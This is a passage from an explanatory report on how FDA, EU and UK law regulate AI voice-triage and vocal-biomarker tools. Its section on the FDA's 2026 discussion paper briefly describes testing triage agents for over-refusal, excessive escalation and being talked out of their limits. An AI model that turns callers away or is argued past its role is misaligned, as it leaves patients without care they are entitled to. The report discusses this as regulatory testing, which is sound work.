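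Software for professionals isn't automatically exempt from the device rules. The FDA considers software for time-critical decisions to fail the fourth condition for exemption, because a hurried user has little time to check the reasons for its output and is more likely to trust it. The FDA's examples of devices include software that detects a stroke or sepsis and alerts a clinician. The Copenhagen cardiac arrest software would therefore probably count as a device in the United States, even though dispatchers could ignore its alerts. The FDA also wouldn't enforce the device rules for software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event, but it would for software that predicts one in the next 24 hours.

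Whether triage software counts as a device depends partly on who receives its advice. The guidance defines a health professional as someone licensed, registered or certified to administer health care. Call handlers without clinical training, like those at NHS 111, probably wouldn't qualify, so software that advised such handlers in the United States would be a device even on routine calls.

The first condition is the hardest for systems that analyse audio to meet. One of the FDA's examples of a device is software that analyses the sound of people coughing or reciting sentences to diagnose bronchitis or a sinus infection. Software that uses a vocal biomarker to diagnose a disease is therefore a device, whether a patient or a doctor sees the result. An audio-native tool that detects wheezing would probably fail the condition too, while a tool that uses only a transcript of the caller's words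 might meet it.

If that reading is right, the developer of a tool for nurses has a legal reason to discard the audio, which may be the only evidence that a caller is breathless. This incentive applies mostly to routine calls, since a tool for urgent decisions counts as a device with or without audio. But someone who calls about a routine problem may turn out to be seriously ill.

FDA guidance describes how the agency currently interprets the statute. The statute binds companies but the guidance doesn't, so a company can argue for another reading. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought it added conditions that weren't in the statute. Under the more permissive 2026 version, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against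 software that gives a clinician a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

### The exception for symptom questionnaires

Software that advises patients is a device, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules for the lower-risk functions listed in *Examples of Software Functions for Which the FDA Will Exercise Enforcement Discretion*. One of these functions uses a checklist of symptoms to suggest possible conditions and advise when to see a professional. Another uses a questionnaire to recommend the most suitable type of health care facility.

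The second example closely describes telephone triage. A company could argue that an agent which asks Mr Robson about his chest and recommends the emergency department is only a spoken questionnaire. That argument is strongest for a fixed list of questions with fixed answers, and weaker for a language model that interprets free speech and chooses what to ask next, because the model can make errors that a checklist can't. The FDA could also withdraw the exception without a new law, so relying on it is risky for a triage business.

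### Wellness scores

Under its *General Wellness* (2026) guidance, the FDA doesn't examine low-risk products whose only purpose is to support a healthy lifestyle. A maker may claim that a product helps people manage stress, but not that it treats an anxiety disorder. The product may estimate some bodily measurements without piercing the skin and show how they change. It may also suggest seeing a professional, provided it doesn't name a disease, call the result abnormal, use a clinical threshold or give continuing alerts to manage a condition.

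Under the FDA's general wellness guidance, an app might avoid review if it tells a user "Your voice sounds more strained than usual, and you may want to talk to someone," but not if it says "Your voice shows signs of depression," even though the same model could produce both messages. The milder wording doesn't make the model more accurate, and the guidance warns that a product's inclusion doesn't establish that it is safe or effective. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* notes that the guidance doesn't specifically address AI products, so developers can't always tell whether it covers theirs.

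A wellness score used on a triage line would probably lose this protection, because a score sold to help nurses decide who needs care has a medical purpose.

### What the FDA's advisers discussed

On 6 November 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI devices for mental health. The agency asked about a hypothetical therapy app for adults with major depression, first on prescription and then in versions people could buy and use without a clinician. The committee, whose advice isn't binding, didn't specifically consider telephone triage, but much of what it discussed would apply.

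According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), members wanted trials of the prescription app to exclude as few people as possible and to report how often the software missed a safety event. Fewer exclusions would be a change for vocal biomarkers, since Kintsugi's trials left out people with Parkinson's disease or a stroke. Members also wanted testing to begin under a clinician's supervision and proceed in steps, and labels to disclose that the user is dealing with AI and explain how the product escalates in a crisis.

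The members thought software that diagnoses depression without a clinician was much riskier. It would have to rule out other illnesses, judge severity and detect suicidal thoughts, and they thought the AI of the time couldn't do this reliably. Models have improved since, but an automated triage line has to do much the same three tasks, usually within minutes and for every kind of illness.

One committee member asked how to stop companies from promising human oversight and then employing too few people. Chase Chick, who runs the app company Gray Sky AI, replied that regulations must require enough licensed professionals for the number of users. The same concern applies to triage, where a rule that a nurse must be available does little for a caller who waits 17 minutes to reach one.

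### The August 2026 discussion paper

The FDA set out its most detailed thinking on generative AI in a discussion paper in August 2026. According to the agency's page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, it is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. The comment period closed on 19 October. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, providers and companies sent hundreds of comments.

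The FDA's discussion paper rates risk on two scales: how independently the software acts, and how much harm a wrong output could do. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) contrasts a score for future heart risk, which leaves the decision to the reader, with an instruction to seek emergency care. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by Innolitics, a consultancy that sells regulatory services, lists advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain as high risk. Software that tells a user what to do is still giving an instruction if it adds "talk to your doctor".

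That ranking is hard to reconcile with the exception for questionnaires. Under the exception, the FDA may choose not to regulate a product that recommends a type of facility, but the paper treats the same recommendation as dangerous if the patient has chest pain. Patients are also less able than clinicians to spot a mistake, so Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says products for patients may need stricter controls.

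Before release, the maker would test the finished product, not just the language model inside it, on up to ten kinds of competence, five of which cover problems that arise on triage calls.

| Competence | What the tests would look for |
|---|---|
| Recognising danger | Slow escalation, false reassurance, and escalating too little or too much |
| Staying within its role | Being talked out of its limits, but also over-refusal |
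| Gathering information | Missing follow-up questions and settling on an answer too early |
| Robustness | Different answers when the same case is reworded or run again |
| Subgroup performance | Differences by demographic group, dialect, accent and literacy |

Counting over-refusal as a failure is useful, because a test that scored only harmful answers would reward a system for turning callers away. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the paper also counts excessive escalation as harm because it can lead to unnecessary care, anxiety, strain on services and a loss of trust over time. Innolitics' summary doesn't mention dysarthria, background noise or callers in distress.

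Riskier products would then go through more realistic checks. These range from running the software on past patients' data, to using it silently alongside normal care or testing it in conversations with trained actors, to running a prospective study or randomised trial.

The paper's most contested idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before release tests only one version of the software in one group of patients, and that the cost can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. At the 2025 meeting, Michael Abrams of the campaign group Public Citizen warned that the FDA too often approves products first and looks for problems later. Diana Zuckerman, who leads a research group, doubted that an understaffed agency could keep up with software that changes constantly.

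The sceptics have the better argument about triage, at least for emergencies. Checking samples of transcripts won't reveal many of the missed emergencies, so monitoring could replace some pre-release evidence only if the maker also links calls to patients' later records.

Monitoring is essential because the model inside a product can change after release, which can also change how often the product refuses to answer. The paper raises the question of how makers should handle updates from the model's developer. One option is to repeat the original tests after every such update, under a plan the FDA has approved in advance.

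### Has the FDA authorised a voice product?

Whether the FDA has authorised a device that uses generative AI depends on what counts as one. A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive after August 2026 that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that uses generative AI. However, Innolitics reports that in December 2025 the FDA cleared an UpDoc product that uses a language model under a clinician's supervision.

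Both accounts could be true. Innolitics describes UpDoc's product as a fixed protocol with a conversational interface, so the FDA may have counted only the protocol as the device. That is a guess, and the department's statement is the more authoritative of the two accounts. Neither account settles whether the FDA has authorised an older type of classifier that diagnoses illness from the voice.

MedTech Dive reports that an FDA pilot called TEMPO exempts participating companies from review before release while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent, so some Americans may soon receive therapy from an AI without FDA authorisation. Participation does not mean that the FDA endorses the product.

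A health service can check a seller's claim by asking for the FDA's decision number and reading the intended use listed with it. For example, a clearance for following up existing patients between appointments would not cover triage of new patients with chest pain.

### Accent, language and disability in US law

Civil-rights law applies to the hospital or clinic that uses a tool, even if the tool isn't a medical device. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule under that section covers "patient care decision support tools", a term broad enough to include triage software. Since May 2025, providers have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure any of these characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from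 using those tools.

It is unclear how that duty applies to sound. An audio-native model has no field marked "national origin", but it receives the caller's accent with every word. A provider could argue that the accent isn't an input that measures anything. The general ban on discrimination applies either way, and a provider would have trouble defending itself if it knew its system made far more errors with one group's speech and did nothing.

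The same rule requires providers to take reasonable steps to give people with limited English meaningful access, which often means offering a free, qualified interpreter. If a provider uses machine translation for a critical text, a qualified human translator must review it. Nobody can do that review during an emergency call, so the safest policy is to bring in an interpreter rather than rely on the software's Spanish.

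For callers like Mrs Hall, the Americans with Disabilities Act may matter more. Its regulations require automated telephone systems to work in real time for people who use text telephones or relay services. In one type of relay service, a trained operator listens to a caller with a speech disability and repeats the words clearly. A voice agent that hangs up on the operator, or mistakes the operator for the patient, would deny Mrs Hall access to triage. Even if the call works, the agent hears the operator's voice instead of hers, so it has to ask whether her slurring has become worse.

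In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule that dealt with gender identity. It left the provisions on decision tools, interpreters and disability in place, but a later administration can rewrite a rule more easily than Congress can change the statute it implements.

Hospitals can also voluntarily follow guidance on using AI responsibly, which the Joint Commission, the accreditor of most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published in September 2025. The two organizations announced that a voluntary certification would follow. Under the guidance, hospitals should assess bias, monitor quality and report safety events. It covers how a hospital manages its tools, so a certificate wouldn't show that a particular voice agent triages accurately.

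### The European Union

The Medical Device Regulation, one of two EU laws that can apply to the same call, classifies software by the harm a wrong decision could cause. Under its Rule 11, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa, or in class IIb if the decision could cause serious deterioration in a person's health, or in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Most other software is in class I, where the maker can usually certify its own product. Software in any higher class needs assessment by an independent organization called a notified body.

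Read literally, Rule 11 could put a system in class III if it decides whether heart attack patients go to hospital or stay at home. In practice, the class depends heavily on the purpose the maker declares. A product described as collecting symptoms for a nurse may get a lower class than one described as deciding urgency, even if busy nurses accept whatever it suggests.

The other law is the AI Act of 2024, whose list of high-risk uses includes evaluating and classifying emergency calls, setting priorities for dispatching ambulances, and triaging emergency patients. This entry would clearly cover Mr Robson's call to an ambulance service, but probably not Mrs Hall's call to her family doctor about a rash. An out-of-hours line is less clear, since only some callers have an emergency. Software outside the list can still be high-risk if it is a medical device that needs assessment by a notified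 body.

The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep logs and use data that represent the people and setting it is meant for. Where appropriate, the supplier must state in the instructions how well the system performs for specific groups. People must be able to oversee, override and stop the system. The supplier must also monitor it after release and report serious incidents. The health service's duties include assigning trained people to oversee the system, and a public service must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use.

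These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the AI Act shortly before then, and they don't apply yet. Parliament voted for the amendment on 16 June, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

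Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new deadline for systems on the high-risk list, which includes emergency triage. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that date. For AI built into products under certain EU safety laws, Cuatrecasas gives a new deadline of 2 August 2028. The 2024 Act put medical devices in this second group, but in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving them to a group with much lighter duties under the Act. Developers of a triage system that is both a medical device and on the high-risk list should plan for the earlier date.

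The AI Act also treats emotion differently from physical symptoms. Software that infers emotions from the voice counts as emotion recognition, which is on the Act's high-risk list, and whoever uses it must tell the people exposed to it. The Act's introductory text excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from emotion recognition. A distress score like the one in *TRIDENT* would probably count as emotion recognition, while a count of Mr Robson's pauses for breath, which is the more useful measurement, would not.

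### The United Kingdom

Voice triage in Britain falls under device law and health service standards, because the country has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) covers symptom checkers in *Appendix 1* of its guidance on stand-alone software. The appendix describes software into which members of the public enter their symptoms, and lists outputs such as a red flag or a suggestion to visit a GP or an emergency department. Software that gives a shortlist of matching conditions, or the likelihood of a match, may be a device.

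The appendix describes users who enter symptoms manually, which doesn't quite fit a caller who speaks to an agent. But the purpose is the same, and it would be odd if taking spoken instead of typed input exempted the software from device law.

British device law still follows older European rules, which put much of this software in class I and let the maker declare for itself that the product complies. A product may therefore reach patients in Britain without the independent assessment it would need under Rule 11, and registration with the MHRA isn't evidence that anyone has checked the product's accuracy.

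In England, NHS standards add separate requirements. DCB0129 requires the maker of a health IT system to appoint a clinician responsible for safety, keep a hazard log and explain why the remaining risks are acceptable. DCB0160 requires similar work from the organisation that installs the system.

Ufonia's agent Dora, which phones patients after cataract surgery, is an example of how the two standards fit together. Ufonia would need to consider what happens if Dora mishears "I can't see" as "I can see". The hospital would need to consider what happens if Dora correctly reports a problem on a Friday evening and nobody reads the report until Monday. Both hazard logs would be needed, because Ufonia doesn't control the hospital's staffing and the hospital can't inspect how the software works.

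NHS organisations must also make reasonable adjustments for disabled people under the Equality Act 2010. For Mrs Hall, that might mean a direct way to reach a person if the software can't process her speech.

### What the rules leave out

None of these regimes specifically requires a maker to test a triage system on accented, dysarthric, noisy or distressed speech. The FDA's discussion paper comes closest because it mentions accents and dialects, but it is not binding. The AI Act requires representative data, which should lead a careful maker to include all four kinds of speech, though a less careful one could argue that a mix of ages, sexes and regions is enough.

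There is little research on the law itself. Malo, Bouhouita-Guermech and colleagues (2026), in *Using voice and speech data in healthcare*, reviewed 65 articles on the ethical, legal and social questions that voice data raise. They found that the rules are unclear and conflict between jurisdictions, and that few studies looked closely at under-represented groups.

Until regulators ask for such tests, a health service can write them into its contract with the supplier. The service could require results for each kind of speech before the first call and again whenever the underlying model changes.

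| Regime | Legal force | Intended users | Subgroup performance | Human oversight | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device rules | Binding on devices, but not enforced for some | Maker must state them | Varies with the device and its special controls | Varies with the intended use | Incident reports, and sometimes a monitoring plan |
| FDA discussion paper | None | Patients may need more protection than clinicians | Would test demographics, dialects, accents and literacy | More independent software needs more evidence | Would repeat tests, review samples and watch for drift |
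| US civil-rights law | Binding on providers, with some rules only for those that take federal money | Everyone the provider serves | Reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination | Human review of critical machine translations | Continuing duty |
| EU device law | Binding | Maker must state them | Clinical evidence for the intended patients | No general rule for AI | Surveillance and incident reports |
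| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Supplier must state the purpose and setting | Representative data, and results for specific groups where appropriate | People must be able to override and stop the system | Monitoring, logs and incident reports |
| UK device law and NHS standards | Binding, with the NHS standards applying in England | Maker must state them | No specific test, but equality law applies | A named clinician responsible for safety | Incident reports and an up-to-date hazard log |
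| Joint Commission guidance | Voluntary | Hospitals and other health organisations | Assessment of risk and bias | Governance by the organisation | Quality monitoring and voluntary reports |
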